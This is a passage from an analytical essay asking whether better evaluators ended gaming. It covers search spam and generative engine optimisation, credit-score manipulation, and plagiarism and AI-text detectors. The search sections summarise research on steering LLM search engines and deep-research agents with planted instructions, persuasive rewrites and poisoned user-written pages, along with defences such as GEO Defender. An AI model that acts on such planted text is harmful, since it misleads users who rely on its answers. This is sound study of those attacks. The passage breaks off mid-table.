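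The study was exploratory and covered a single genre, which the researchers picked because reviewers' interests conflict so strongly with readers'. Its findings may not apply to searches for, say, a historical date. The researchers also got Google's results through Startpage, a privacy service that passes them on, rather than from Google directly.

Link farms, keyword stuffing and other long-established tricks seem to have become rare in Google's results, even for queries that attract manipulators. In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected Google's top 50 results for 11,800 keywords, which were either trending searches or terms linked to illegal goods. They looked for five such tricks and confirmed 1,602 cases, about 0.3% of a possible 590,000 results. Their classifiers may have missed some cases,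 and they did not look for content farms or weak reviews.

### Engines that write the answer

Some newer search engines use a large language model (LLM) to write an answer and cite a few sources. They are a good test of the prediction because a model that can process what a page means should be harder to fool with repeated keywords or purchased links.

Chen and colleagues took 1,000 of the manipulated pages that had succeeded on Google, 200 for each method, and ran the matching queries three times on nine AI engines. The engines blocked 99.78% of the attacks.

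Most of the blocking happened before a model had to judge the page. On average, engines stopped 15.7% of attacks by answering without searching, 98.2% of the rest by not retrieving the manipulated page, and 85.2% of those still remaining by leaving the retrieved page out of the answer. ChatGPT did not search for about three quarters of the queries, usually because it treated them as statements instead of questions.

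The choice of pages also helps to explain the result. The researchers picked pages that had already fooled Google on a particular query, so almost any other engine would have ranked them lower, even if it was no better at detecting manipulation. Another of their experiments supports this. Most AI engines reword a user's query before searching, and when Chen and colleagues ran the reworded queries on Google itself, 98.16% no longer brought up the manipulated page. Slightly different wording was enough to defeat most of these attacks, without any judgement about the page's quality.

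### Text written for the model

Manipulators can also adapt to AI search engines. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means editing content so that these engines show or cite it more prominently. Chen and colleagues tested it by building 450 websites, 50 for each of nine approaches, all promoting different brands of the same type of product. They asked the engines to recommend products from these sites. Pages that mixed advertising into copied news text, an older technique that had worked best in the first experiment, accounted for less than 4% of the successes on every engine. Pages with shorter paragraphs did much better, supplying between 37% and 60% of the successes on four engines. If all nine approaches had been equally effective, each would have supplied 11%.

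These figures are shares of the successful attempts, so they don't show how often manipulation worked. They also leave out ChatGPT and Gemini, because the older models the researchers used for those two refused to open the test sites.

Splitting up a paragraph adds no information about a product, but an honest editor might do it to help readers, so it can be hard to tell manipulation from ordinary editing. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) met the same difficulty in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. They manipulated Bing and Perplexity, sometimes with planted instructions like those that attackers hide in email, and sometimes with text that was merely persuasive. If a user asks for the best and cheapest smartphone, a model is likely to recommend a site that claims to sell exactly that, even if the claim is false. Conventional search advice also encourages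 site owners to match their text to people's queries. To penalise only the dishonest owners, a judge might have to establish whether each claim was true.

*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods of promoting an item in a list ranked by a language model, using small or older models. The weakest methods needed the most access, since they used the model's internal weights to compute a string of text. They moved an item up by less than a third of a place in a list of ten. The six best styles of ordinary rewriting needed no access and gained between 0.7 and 1.1 places. The most effective method tried many versions on the ranker and kept the best, as Graham feared spammers would do with shared filters.

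Another language model was then used to pick out the altered descriptions. It could distinguish the output of every effective method from clean text. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 6% of honest descriptions, the trial-and-error method and several rewriting styles kept most of their gain, so a marketplace that used this detector would still have manipulated rankings.

Some attackers don't need a website of their own. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied AI agents that run many searches and then write a long report with citations. Running many searches may not protect an agent from a single bad page, because on many topics the searches kept leading to the same few pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, where almost anyone can add text.

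The researchers simulated an attack on three open systems by altering the search results the agents received, rather than the live web. The attack worked with as few as 13 words added to one result. When the altered result reached an agent, 38–51% of its reports mentioned the item the added text promoted. In another test, with 460 risky questions about health supplements, altering one page led agents to recommend a made-up compound 10% of the time.

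Zhang and colleagues could not fully test commercial agents without planting false text on real sites. But Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from pages that users can write on, so it may be vulnerable too. After an early version of the study became public, several online communities reported that people were already targeting them with text meant to influence AI answers. The researchers found no defence without a drawback. Excluding all user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse, and simple checks for unusual text were unreliable.

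### A defence that works on known methods

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, had more success with a system called GEO Defender. Its first part trains the program that selects pages for the language model to favour original pages over versions that a GEO method has rewritten. The second part is written advice that the language model receives with each query. The advice describes signs of manipulation, as well as features that look suspicious but are common in legitimate pages. Another model writes this advice by comparing cases where the defence succeeded with cases where it failed.

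In Li and colleagues' main test, each query came with ten pages, one of which a GEO method had rewritten without changing its facts. Across seven methods and five models, GEO Defender cut the share of answers that used the rewritten page as a source from 50.32% to 6.20%. The models did not become more reluctant to use the other pages. The defence also gave substantial protection against four methods it had not been trained on. Simply telling the models to watch for manipulated sources lowered the average share only to 46.98%.

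Without any defence, GPT-5.5 used the rewritten page in 45.45% of answers and Claude Opus 4.8 in 52.92%, while three open models ranged from 49.35% to 52.76%. Li and colleagues chose GPT-5.5 and Claude as state-of-the-art models, although newer ones have since replaced them. Claude was the easiest of the five to influence, and GPT-5.5 was only slightly harder to influence than the others. General ability gave little protection, far less than training against this specific kind of manipulation.

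The 50.32% figure overstates what manipulation achieved. The rewritten page was already relevant, and the selection program sent five of the ten pages to the model, so an average page had an even chance of reaching it without any rewriting. The reduction to 6.20% also means that a page with accurate facts almost disappeared from the answers because of how somebody had presented them. The same could happen to an honest writer who adds statistics and citations to help readers. The models kept using the other pages, which suggests that this is uncommon, at least in the test.

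Nobody had designed any of the seven methods to get past GEO Defender. Graham's filter also did very well in the months before spammers responded to it.

### Google extends its rules to AI answers

On May 15, 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to AI-written answers in its search engine, according to its *Latest documentation updates*. Google had previously defined spam as content meant to deceive users or to manipulate its systems "in order to rank highly". The current definition includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search".

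In a new guide for site owners, Google makes a version of the old prediction. It calls producing large numbers of pages to manipulate rankings or AI answers "an ineffective long-term strategy". Its reasons are that quantity doesn't make a site better and that its AI systems have improved at recognising relevant pages. The forecast is hedged, since Google gives no date for "long-term" and no figure that could prove it wrong.

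In addition to its automated systems, Google has staff who review some sites and can penalise them by hand. Since April 2026, they may do so based on spam reports from the public.

Even so, the new rule will be difficult to enforce. Southern (2026) makes this point in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, citing work by Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech. Google can demote a site that breaks its rules. But if the manipulative text is one comment in a long Reddit discussion, demoting the discussion also punishes everyone else who took part, and users may lose a helpful source.

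A similar problem arises when an outsider's page exploits the reputation of the site that hosts it. Google's staff can penalise such pages, but under a change of August 28, 2026, the penalty doesn't apply in results for users in the European Economic Area. There, Google may instead treat the pages as separate from the host and rank them on their own merits. In principle this removes the benefit of using the host's reputation without punishing anyone, but it may take a while, because Google says that the separated pages don't immediately lose the host's ranking signals.

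### Containment of tricks, displacement of effort

Better ranking has worked fairly well against particular tricks. None of the keyword-stuffed pages in Chen and colleagues' first experiment got past the retrieval stage on any engine where they could observe that stage. Better ranking has also made some manipulation more expensive, as Page and colleagues expected, since space on a trusted site costs more than a thousand invented pages. But manipulators kept finding other signals that ranking systems relied on: first links, then bulk text, then a host's reputation, and now the writing style that language models favour. This history shows no sign that manipulation stopped, and because manipulators switched to new methods, it is hard to claim that deterrence reduced the total.

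Manipulation also makes work for the owners of honest sites. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use some form of search optimisation. Much of it is harmless, such as writing a clear page title, but it still takes effort. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* models competing sellers as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but all would be better off if nobody did. The applicants in Hennessy and Goodhart's model are in much the same position.

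The harm to searchers is much harder to estimate than the number of spam sites. A lazy review might lead someone to buy the second-best headphones, a small loss they may never notice, but someone who takes a supplement because an AI report recommended it could be harmed much more.

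## Did better credit models end the gaming of credit scores?

Lenders use credit scores, which come from a formula fitted to the records of past borrowers, to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. They eventually learn whether a borrower repaid, whereas a search engine's operator may never find out whether the page it ranked first was any good. If learning from mistakes could defeat manipulation, it would be likely to do so in credit scoring.

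American lenders mostly rely on the FICO score, which Fair Isaac introduced in 1989. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, describe it as a ranking of borrowers by their chance of credit trouble, anything from one missed payment to bankruptcy, in the next two years. A higher score means lower risk, and nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800. The formula uses the credit reports that three bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) keep on each borrower. Its inputs include past payments, the age of accounts and the amount owed, but not income or savings.

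People can raise a credit score without becoming safer borrowers. They can add a stranger's good history to their file, get a true debt removed from it, or open a new file for a person who doesn't exist. These methods corrupt the record, so a formula that makes better use of the record doesn't necessarily stop them.

### Renting a stranger's history

A credit card holder can add an authorised user, typically a spouse or child, who may spend on the card but does not owe the debt. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010), a Federal Reserve study, explains how a rule against discrimination made these accounts valuable to strangers. Women had complained that lenders reported joint accounts in the husband's name alone. Since 1975, a federal regulation has required lenders to report an account for a spouse who is an authorised user, and to consider it when that spouse applies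 for credit. Lenders generally reported all authorised users without marking which were spouses, so FICO's scores counted the account for every authorised user. A new user's credit file immediately showed the account's whole history, including the years before that person was added.

Around 2007, companies began to sell the benefit of other people's credit histories. A customer paid to be added to a stranger's well-kept account, and the company gave the account holder part of the fee. The customer got the account's history but no card or account number. This became known as piggybacking.

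Inman (2007), a property news service, reported on June 5 that Fair Isaac planned to stop counting authorised users' accounts in FICO 08, the next version of its credit score. Fair Isaac said the new version would still predict better than the old one. Its chief executive, Mark Greene, promised to "do whatever it takes to protect the reliability and accuracy" of the scores.

Some lenders then told Fair Isaac that equal-credit law required them to count authorized-user accounts, especially for spouses, according to American Banker's *Fair Isaac To Keep Authorized Card Account Users In FICO 08* (2008). On July 31, 2008, Fair Isaac (2008) announced that its scientists had found a way to restore the accounts while "materially reducing" the effect of tampering. It said more than 50 million spouses and other genuine users would still benefit. The announcement didn't explain how the formula would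 distinguish them from strangers who paid to be added, or how often it would be wrong.

These were product claims, and neither was a forecast that gaming would end. The 2008 claim is also hedged, since almost any improvement could count as a material reduction. A new formula protects only the lenders who use it, and a TransUnion director told American Banker that lenders could take years to build a new score into their systems.

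### How much a rented account was worth

Under older versions of FICO, an authorised user could gain up to 400 points, according to American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*. This maximum gives little indication of how much the typical customer gained.

Avery and colleagues estimated the average gain with a model built to imitate commercial scores. Its scores run from 0 to 100 and show a borrower's rank, so a quarter of people score 25 or less. The researchers added the same imaginary card to each of 232,467 credit records from June 2003. The card dated from 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments.

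Scores rose by 6.9 points on average. Borrowers whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points, from a starting average of 37.9. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, whom lenders consider the riskiest, moved up to the next category.

The card helped people with little credit history much more than people who had recently missed payments. Among subprime borrowers, about half of those with two or fewer accounts of their own moved up a category, compared with only 7.9% of those with at least two late payments in the previous two years. Companies sold rented accounts to people with poor credit, some of whom may have gained little. The study's records don't show how many people bought them, because they date from before the trade took off.

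Avery and colleagues also tested a score that ignored authorised-user accounts, as Fair Isaac had first planned. When they rebuilt their model without those accounts, a standard measure of how well it separated good borrowers from bad fell only from 57.1 to 57.0. VantageScore, a rival to FICO, already left the accounts out. Fair Isaac could apparently have closed this loophole with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but genuine authorised users with few accounts of their own would have lost about five points on average. The obstacle was lenders' reading of the law, which a more capable model would not have changed.

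### The cutoff at 620

Lenders also respond to scores, and in the American mortgage boom of the 2000s their response may have mattered more than anything borrowers did. Many lenders sold their loans to investors, who bundled them into securities. Investors could see an applicant's score, but not what a loan officer might learn by asking questions, such as whether the applicant's job was secure. Economists call facts such as the score hard information, and facts such as job security soft information.

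Keys and colleagues looked for the effect of these sales in more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, had warned against lending to people with scores below 620. A borrower with a score of 621 is barely safer than one with 619. But among loans that required little proof of income, investors held more than twice as many to borrowers just above the cutoff as to borrowers just below it.

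Loans just above 620 were roughly half a percentage point to one point more likely to default within two years than loans just below it, even though their higher scores should have made them very slightly safer. The average default rate was 5%. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders checked the applicants above 620 less carefully because they expected to sell the loans. They doubted that borrowers had raised their own scores past 620, since improving a score takes three to six months and hitting an exact target is hard.

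*Securitization and Moral Hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2011) gave a different explanation. Its data, which included loans that lenders had kept, also showed jumps in the number of loans and the default rate at a score of 620. But the share of loans that lenders sold did not jump there, so easier sales could not explain the higher default rate. Bubb and Kaufman argued that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told lenders to use the cutoff to decide how closely to examine each applicant. Careful checks cost money, so it makes sense to focus them on the riskier applicants below the cutoff.

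Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two separate markets, one for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and one for loans sold to private investors. Bubb and Kaufman answered that at least 18% of the loans in their main sample for 2003 to 2007 had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. The cutoff also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had shut down. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) still found that loan sales had affected how lenders checked subprime borrowers with little paperwork. The published version of Bubb and Kaufman's paper, *Securitization and moral hazard*, maintained that researchers could not use the cutoffs to show this.

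Bubb and Kaufman are more convincing about the 620 cutoff itself, because the original study's main data covered only loans that lenders had sold and so couldn't show whether the share sold changed at the cutoff. But both sides think that lenders checked borrowers less carefully above 620. If the lenders were just following the guidelines, they weren't gaming anything. Even so, their use of the score made it a worse guide to who would repay.

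### Default models and the lenders who used them

*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), a related study that doesn't depend on the cutoff, examined subprime loans issued from 1997 to 2006, when lenders were selling a growing share of them. An earlier version (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) reports that the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Lenders were basing rates more on what investors could see and less on everything else.

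An invented example shows why this would ruin a forecast. Suppose 100 applicants have the same score, but 20 of them are about to lose their jobs. Half of those 20 would default, compared with 2% of the others. A lender who asks about jobs and turns the 20 away would see 2% of its borrowers default. A lender who doesn't ask and lends to all 100 would see nearly 12% default. A model fitted to the first lender's loans would predict 2% for the second lender too, even though nobody has falsified a score.

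Rajan and colleagues found this pattern in real loans. They fitted a model to loans from 1997 to 2000, and it predicted too few defaults on later loans. The errors grew as lenders sold more of their loans. They were largest for borrowers with low scores and small deposits, for whom soft information matters most, and smaller for borrowers who had fully documented their income. When the researchers fitted a model to the first part of the 1997–2000 period and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000, its average error was close to zero.

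Falling house prices also caused defaults, but about half of the prediction error remained after the researchers allowed for them. Goodhart's law applied here even without cheating by borrowers, because the model had been accurate when lenders did their own checks and became unreliable once they stopped.

### A formula that expects people to cheat

Designers who know that people will respond to a formula can plan for that response. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tried this in Kenya, where phone apps offer small loans based partly on how applicants use their phones. More than a quarter of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time, and borrowers had begun to learn which habits raised their credit limits.

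The researchers built a similar app, and 1,557 people recruited around Nairobi took part. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid people based on whether it classified them as, for example, high earners.

The researchers first recorded how people used their phones without rewards. In later weeks, they offered randomly chosen payments for changing a single habit, such as three Kenyan shillings for each text sent. If a small payment produced many extra texts, texting was easy to fake. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages were easier than incoming ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

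The researchers then chose the formula's weights to minimise the errors it would make once people had responded to it. High earners sent fewer texts, so a standard formula paid 0.395 cents for each text a person avoided sending. The researchers estimated that each text avoided cost the person 0.035 cents more than the one before, so it was worth avoiding about 11 a week. The new formula cut the payment to 0.107 cents, which made it worth avoiding only about three. Outgoing calls were about 17 times as costly to fake, so their weight fell only from 0.625 to 0.542 cents.

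In the final test, the app showed some people the exact formula and told others only what the formula was meant to predict. The table gives the average results for predictions of income, intelligence and phone activity, for which payments averaged about $3.

| Typical error | Standard formula | Formula that allows for gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Formula kept secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Formula shown to users | $4.93 | $4.31 |

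When people could see how they were scored, a formula designed to allow for gaming had about 13% less error than the standard one. It still did worse when public than the standard formula did when secret, so it replaced only part of the protection that secrecy gave. People also kept changing their behaviour, much like the applicants in Hennessy and Goodhart's model.

The experiment is encouraging but a long way from a working credit score. Each result for a visible formula is based on fewer than 260 weekly observations, and nobody had a loan to repay. The phone data also predicted income poorly to begin with, explaining only about 2% of its variation.

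Björkegren and colleagues compared their formula, which anticipates gaming, with the usual approach, in which a company keeps its formula secret and refits it as people adapt. They simulated the usual approach in a case chosen to show how it can fail. A formula refitted to all past data took more than a thousand rounds to come close to theirs. When the refitting used only the latest round, the formula alternated indefinitely between two bad versions. Even with perfect data, then, a company that keeps refitting its formula may never catch up with the gaming.

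### False disputes and invented borrowers

Unlike the people in Kenya, who could change only their habits, American borrowers can also get their credit records changed. TransUnion calls the removal of accurate negative information from a credit report "credit washing." Kiplinger's *The Hidden Credit Report Crisis That Could Cost You Thousands* (May 2026) reports that credit-repair firms flood the bureaus with disputes, and that a bureau must delete a disputed item, even a true one, if it can't respond within 30 to 45 days.

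Another version relies on protections for victims of identity theft. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, warned about it in *Influencers are pushing this illegal trick to “fix” your credit report* (2026). According to an alert passed on by the group FRPA, influencers were telling people to report their own debts as the work of identity thieves, which is a crime.

Other fraudsters create synthetic identities, which combine real and false details to invent a borrower. A score can describe such a file accurately and still be worthless, because nobody exists to repay the debt. TransUnion (2025) reported that synthetic identities and credit washing were raising losses on car loans even among borrowers whose credit tier had traditionally meant lower risk. Any newer score that uses the same files has this problem, however well it weighs the signals in them.

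### Attempts, losses and honest borrowers

Attempts to game credit scores have continued, though the figures come mainly from TransUnion, which sells tools for detecting fraud. It estimates lenders' exposure, or the total credit available to suspected synthetic identities. ABA Banking Journal's *Report finds lenders increasingly targeted by fake identity scams* (2024) puts this exposure at $3.2 billion in mid-2024, up 7% from a year earlier, and reports that the share of newly opened accounts belonging to these identities rose by 18%. Exposure had passed $3.3 billion by the end of 2024, according to FF News' *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data*. The estimates cover only some types of credit, and TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) says the true exposure may be larger.

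The success rate is harder to establish. An invented borrower who takes a loan and disappears can look like an ordinary customer who stopped paying, so the lender may never find out that someone gamed its score. Lenders learn who repaid but not always why the others didn't, which weakens their apparent advantage over search engines.

Exposure also doesn't measure harm, since a fraudster may not use all the credit available to a synthetic identity. The clearest evidence of serious harm in this field comes from mortgages, where lenders' reliance on scores contributed to defaults that the models had not predicted.

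As for *displacement*, FICO 08 may have made rented accounts less valuable, and people now improve their credit files in other ways, but nobody has shown that the same people switched methods. Fraud does seem to concentrate in particular markets. TransUnion found that exposure to synthetic identities rose by 38% among car lenders in the first half of 2023, while it stayed roughly flat or fell in some other industries.

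The *cost of defence* falls partly on honest borrowers, because many disputes are justified. NCLC (2026), a consumer advocacy group, cites an FTC study that found verified errors in one in five consumers' credit reports and serious errors in one in 20. Americans filed 5 million complaints about the three bureaus in 2025. By contrast, an opinion piece in American Banker, by someone who works with banks, reports that some banks receive 1,000 to 2,000 disputes a month and that an estimated 95% or more are bogus. Even if that estimate is right, a bank that rejected 1,000 disputes a month without investigating them could wrongly turn away as many as 50 people each month, including real victims of identity theft.

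## Did plagiarism and AI-text detectors end cheating on written work?

Teachers mark essays to find out what students can do, but somebody else may have written the text. Plagiarism detectors are evaluators that try to establish where a text came from. The best known, Turnitin, began in the late 1990s as Plagiarism.org. John Barrie, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, built it with friends after students started handing in papers that others had posted online for one of his classes.

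### How text matching works

Turnitin breaks a paper into short overlapping fragments and looks for each one in a stored collection. In 2001 it flagged every match of eight or more consecutive words, according to Education Week (2001). A ten-word sentence contains three overlapping eight-word fragments. If all three occur in the same web page, the software highlights the whole sentence and links to the page. By late 2002 the collection held more than a billion documents, including web pages, essays from paper mills (sites that supply ready-made papers) and every paper teachers had already submitted.

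A match shows that two texts share words, which can happen without cheating. For Salon's *The Web's plagiarism police* (1999), a journalist submitted her own thesis, and the service flagged it as plagiarised because it found the copy she had put online. It also flagged a friend's paper for five quotations, all properly marked and cited. Barrie said that a person had to interpret each report.

Matching can also miss real copying. Changing the fifth word of the ten-word sentence removes all three matches, although the early software was a little more flexible than that rule. In Salon's test it flagged a lightly revised passage by Karl Marx but missed word-for-word sentences from Oscar Wilde, Bram Stoker and Ralph Waldo Emerson that a rival program found. An essay written to order has no original to match. In *Plagiarism program panned*, a letter to a Canadian academics' bulletin, Berezin listed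 rewording, obscure sources and hired writers as things the software could not deal with "even in principle".

### What the founder and the press predicted

Barrie's boldest statement was about the market for detection software, not about cheating. "In very short order," he told the American Historical Association (2001), "we'll have it all wrapped up." He expected to dominate the market because no rival would have his database. He was more careful about cheating. He said that Turnitin would ideally deter students as an exam supervisor does. In The Irish Times' *Click click, you're caught*, he hoped that the database would eventually hold so many paper-mill essays that students would be too nervous to use the mills.

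This hope was reasonable because paper mills sell the same essay many times. Once one buyer's teacher has submitted it, the software can recognise every later copy.

The headlines made stronger claims than the people quoted under them. A press release for Barrie's visit to New Zealand was titled *The Days Of The Cheats Are Numbered* (Scoop, 2002), but its text said only that the problem was "gradually being overcome". When British universities prepared to adopt the software, Times Higher Education ran the headline *Filter will root out plagiarism* (2002). Five months later, in *Time runs out for net cheats* (2002), the head of the committee that commissioned the service said it might not be possible to eradicate plagiarism completely. Campus Technology's *Plagiarism* (2001) predicted instead that paper mills and plagiarism checkers "will co-evolve".

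### Did students copy less?

The first large trial showed that the software could catch far more copying than teachers had. Berkeley had detected 48 cases in all of 1995. In a single neurobiology class of 320 students, the new service found 45 unoriginal papers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Online Firm Targets Term Paper Plagiarists*. The students knew that someone would check their papers, but the warning alone did not stop the copying. Barrie thought they either doubted the technology or had gotten away with copying for too long to change.

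The developers reported better results from an earlier scheme, in which they compared new papers with those from previous classes. Barrie and Presti (2000) wrote in *Digital plagiarism* that no student recycled a paper from an earlier science course. But they had no comparison group, and they acknowledged that a student could still reuse a paper in a different class.

*Does the adoption of plagiarism-detection software in higher education reduce plagiarism?* (Youmans, 2011) reports a randomised test at California State University, Northridge, in which a professor told half the students in two classes that Turnitin would scan their term papers. The warning had no effect. *Use of Turnitin software does not deter cheating, study finds* (Times Higher Education, 2012) adds that the test had only 90 students, all of whom had already learned how Turnitin worked. The unwarned half may have suspected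 a scan too, which would hide some of any deterrent effect. Across this experiment and a smaller follow-up, four students clearly broke the rules, and all four had received the warning.

By contrast, Turnitin followed 1,003 American colleges and found that the share of papers with at least half their text matched fell by an average of 39.1% over five years. Plagiarism Today's *New Turnitin Study on the Impact of Plagiarism Detection in Higher Education*, whose author was a paid consultant to a sister service, concluded that students were copying word for word less often. That is plausible, but the figures include no colleges without the software, and the share would also have fallen if students had switched to methods that Turnitin couldn't match.

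At the University of Leicester, detected cases of plagiarism rose when automatic scanning began and later seemed to decline. Badge, Scott and Cann, in *A roll-out of the JISC plagiarism detection service with biological sciences students*, took the apparent decline as evidence of deterrence, but also noticed that a significant number of students were now reusing their own earlier work.

Teaching may do more than the threat of detection. Campus Technology's *Plagiarism Deterred Through Information, Not Threats* (2010) describes an experiment in which a 15-minute online tutorial on what counts as plagiarism and how to avoid it cut incidents by as much as 65%. J-PAL's *Student Plagiarism and Rational Ignorance in the United States* reports that a follow-up survey suggested students had learned the rules rather than come to fear punishment. Three of the four rule-breakers in Youmans's studies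 said they did not know how to use other people's work fairly, so counts of cheating based on detectors may partly reflect ignorance instead of manipulation.

### Paraphrasing software and tortured phrases

Programs that swap words for synonyms gave plagiarists an easy way to break up matching text. Some researchers, and the companies that sell them fake papers, used these programs on scientific articles, where the results can be absurd because technical terms have no synonyms. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) found published papers that called a workflow engine a "work process motor". They collected 30 such phrases and searched for them in a large index of academic literature.

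The odd phrases used to disguise copied text had become a way to detect it, much as "Freee" helped Graham's filter detect spam. Cabanac and colleagues built the Problematic Paper Screener, which flags papers containing several of these tortured phrases. A human then checks them, because people also quote such phrases to discuss them. For example, *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), an essay on the problem, predicts that the screener will flag it.

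Finding new tortured phrases automatically is harder. The best method in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) found 87% of them, but only 61% of the phrases it flagged were tortured. This kind of detection also depends on clumsy software, because a program that paraphrases well would not produce a phrase like "work process motor".

### Essays written to order

Paying someone to write a new essay, which researchers call contract cheating, avoids text matching. In 2001 one large paper mill charged $9.85 a page for a ready-made paper and $19.95 for a new one. If Turnitin made ready-made papers too risky, a student buying a ten-page essay would have to pay about $200 instead of $100. That would deter some students, but not the richer or more desperate ones.

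AVNetwork's *A Final Nail in the Coffin for Turnitin?* reports that essay mills advertised their papers as able to pass Turnitin's check. Turnitin's owner also ran WriteCheck, which let students test a paper for $7.95 before handing it in, according to *Turnitin: Millions Served*. An honest student could use it to find a missing citation, but a cheater could use it to see whether a paper would pass, which is the kind of access to a filter that Graham had worried spammers would get.

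Newton (2018) combined 71 survey samples, some dating back to 1978, with 54,514 participants to estimate how common contract cheating is. On average, 3.52% of students admitted to it. Recent surveys gave much higher figures, and Times Higher Education's *Study* (2018) reported that as many as one in seven recent graduates may have paid or persuaded someone to do an assignment.

These figures are weak. Many of the surveys sampled whoever was easiest to reach, had few replies, and often did not guarantee anonymity, so Newton thought the figures probably understated the problem. The rise may also reflect a general increase in the cheating students admit to. Even if the rise is real, it doesn't show that Turnitin caused it, because students were buying custom papers before Turnitin existed.

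Paper mills also survived, though Barrie had hoped they would disappear. *Case of the Pilfered Paper* cites a university library's 2010 list of 250 online plagiarism sites, most of which were still paper mills rather than custom writing services.

To detect custom-written essays, Turnitin developed a tool, planned for release in 2019, that compares a paper with the student's usual style. The University of Oxford told its staff that the tool could only identify cases for experts to investigate. A student's style can change for honest reasons, such as help from a good tutor, and the comparison works only if the student wrote the earlier essays.

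### OpenAI's detector of 2023

In February 2020, EdSurge's *Are Algorithmically-Generated Term Papers the Next Big Challenge to Academic Integrity?* carried a forecast that automatic essay generators would be good enough for cheats "within five years". ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, met that forecast in less than three years. It could write a new essay on any topic at almost no cost, which removed the price barrier to custom essays.

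OpenAI released its own detector on January 31, 2023. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that, on a set of difficult English texts, the detector caught 26% of AI writing and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. At those rates, in a class of 100 students, 20 of whom had used AI, it would catch about five and wrongly accuse about seven. OpenAI warned teachers not to rely on the detector as their main evidence, and withdrew it on July 20, 2023, because of its low accuracy.

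The company said that developers could retrain detectors after successful attacks, but that "it is unclear whether detection has an advantage in the long-term".

### A limit on every possible detector

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues used a proof to argue that no detector, however capable, could work well if AI writing became similar enough to human writing.

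The first is total variation distance (TV), which measures how much two distributions differ. For any collection of possible texts, a machine's text has some chance of falling in it, and so does a human's. TV is the largest difference between those two chances across all collections. It is 0 if humans and machines write identically and 1 if their texts never overlap.

The second is AUROC, a common measure of detector accuracy. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

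A detector flags some collection of texts, so its catch rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. AUROC is the area under a graph of the catch rate against the false-positive rate. The best possible graph starts at a height of TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1, and then stays there. The area under it gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A teacher would probably care more about how many AI essays a detector catches at a tolerable rate of false accusations. With the same TV, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest essays can catch at most 21% of AI-written ones.

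The proof sets a limit for each value of TV but doesn't establish what the value is. Sadasivan and colleagues gave some evidence that more advanced models produce text closer to human text, but they acknowledged that TV is hard to estimate.

They also tested detectors on text that a second AI model had paraphrased several times. One detector looked for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's word choices. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its catch rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. Another stored a model's outputs and searched them for similar passages, much like Turnitin, and its accuracy fell from 100% to below 60%. Human raters gave 89% of the passages from one paraphrasing program high marks for grammar or text quality, and 70% high marks for keeping the original content.

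### More text makes detection easier

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but replied that it applies to judging a single sample. A small difference becomes easier to detect as samples accumulate, just as enough tosses will reveal that a coin is slightly biased. The TV between two batches of text approaches 1 as the batches grow, unless the two sources are identical. By their formula, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving the TV between human and machine writing quadruples the amount of text needed.

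The argument's main example is a social media account whose many posts all come from either a person or a bot. A student may hand in only a few essays a term, and might write one alone, generate the next and edit a third with AI. The simplest version of the argument assumes independent samples from one source, so it doesn't apply neatly to such a student. Longer essays do make detection easier, and OpenAI's detector also became more reliable as texts got longer.

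### How accurate detectors are now

The AI writing that people commonly produced in 2025 was much easier to detect than the bound had led many to fear. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels, and had four language models write counterparts of similar length and content. They then ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to avoid detection.

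| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed | AI passages missed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | Almost none of the longer ones, slightly more of the short ones |
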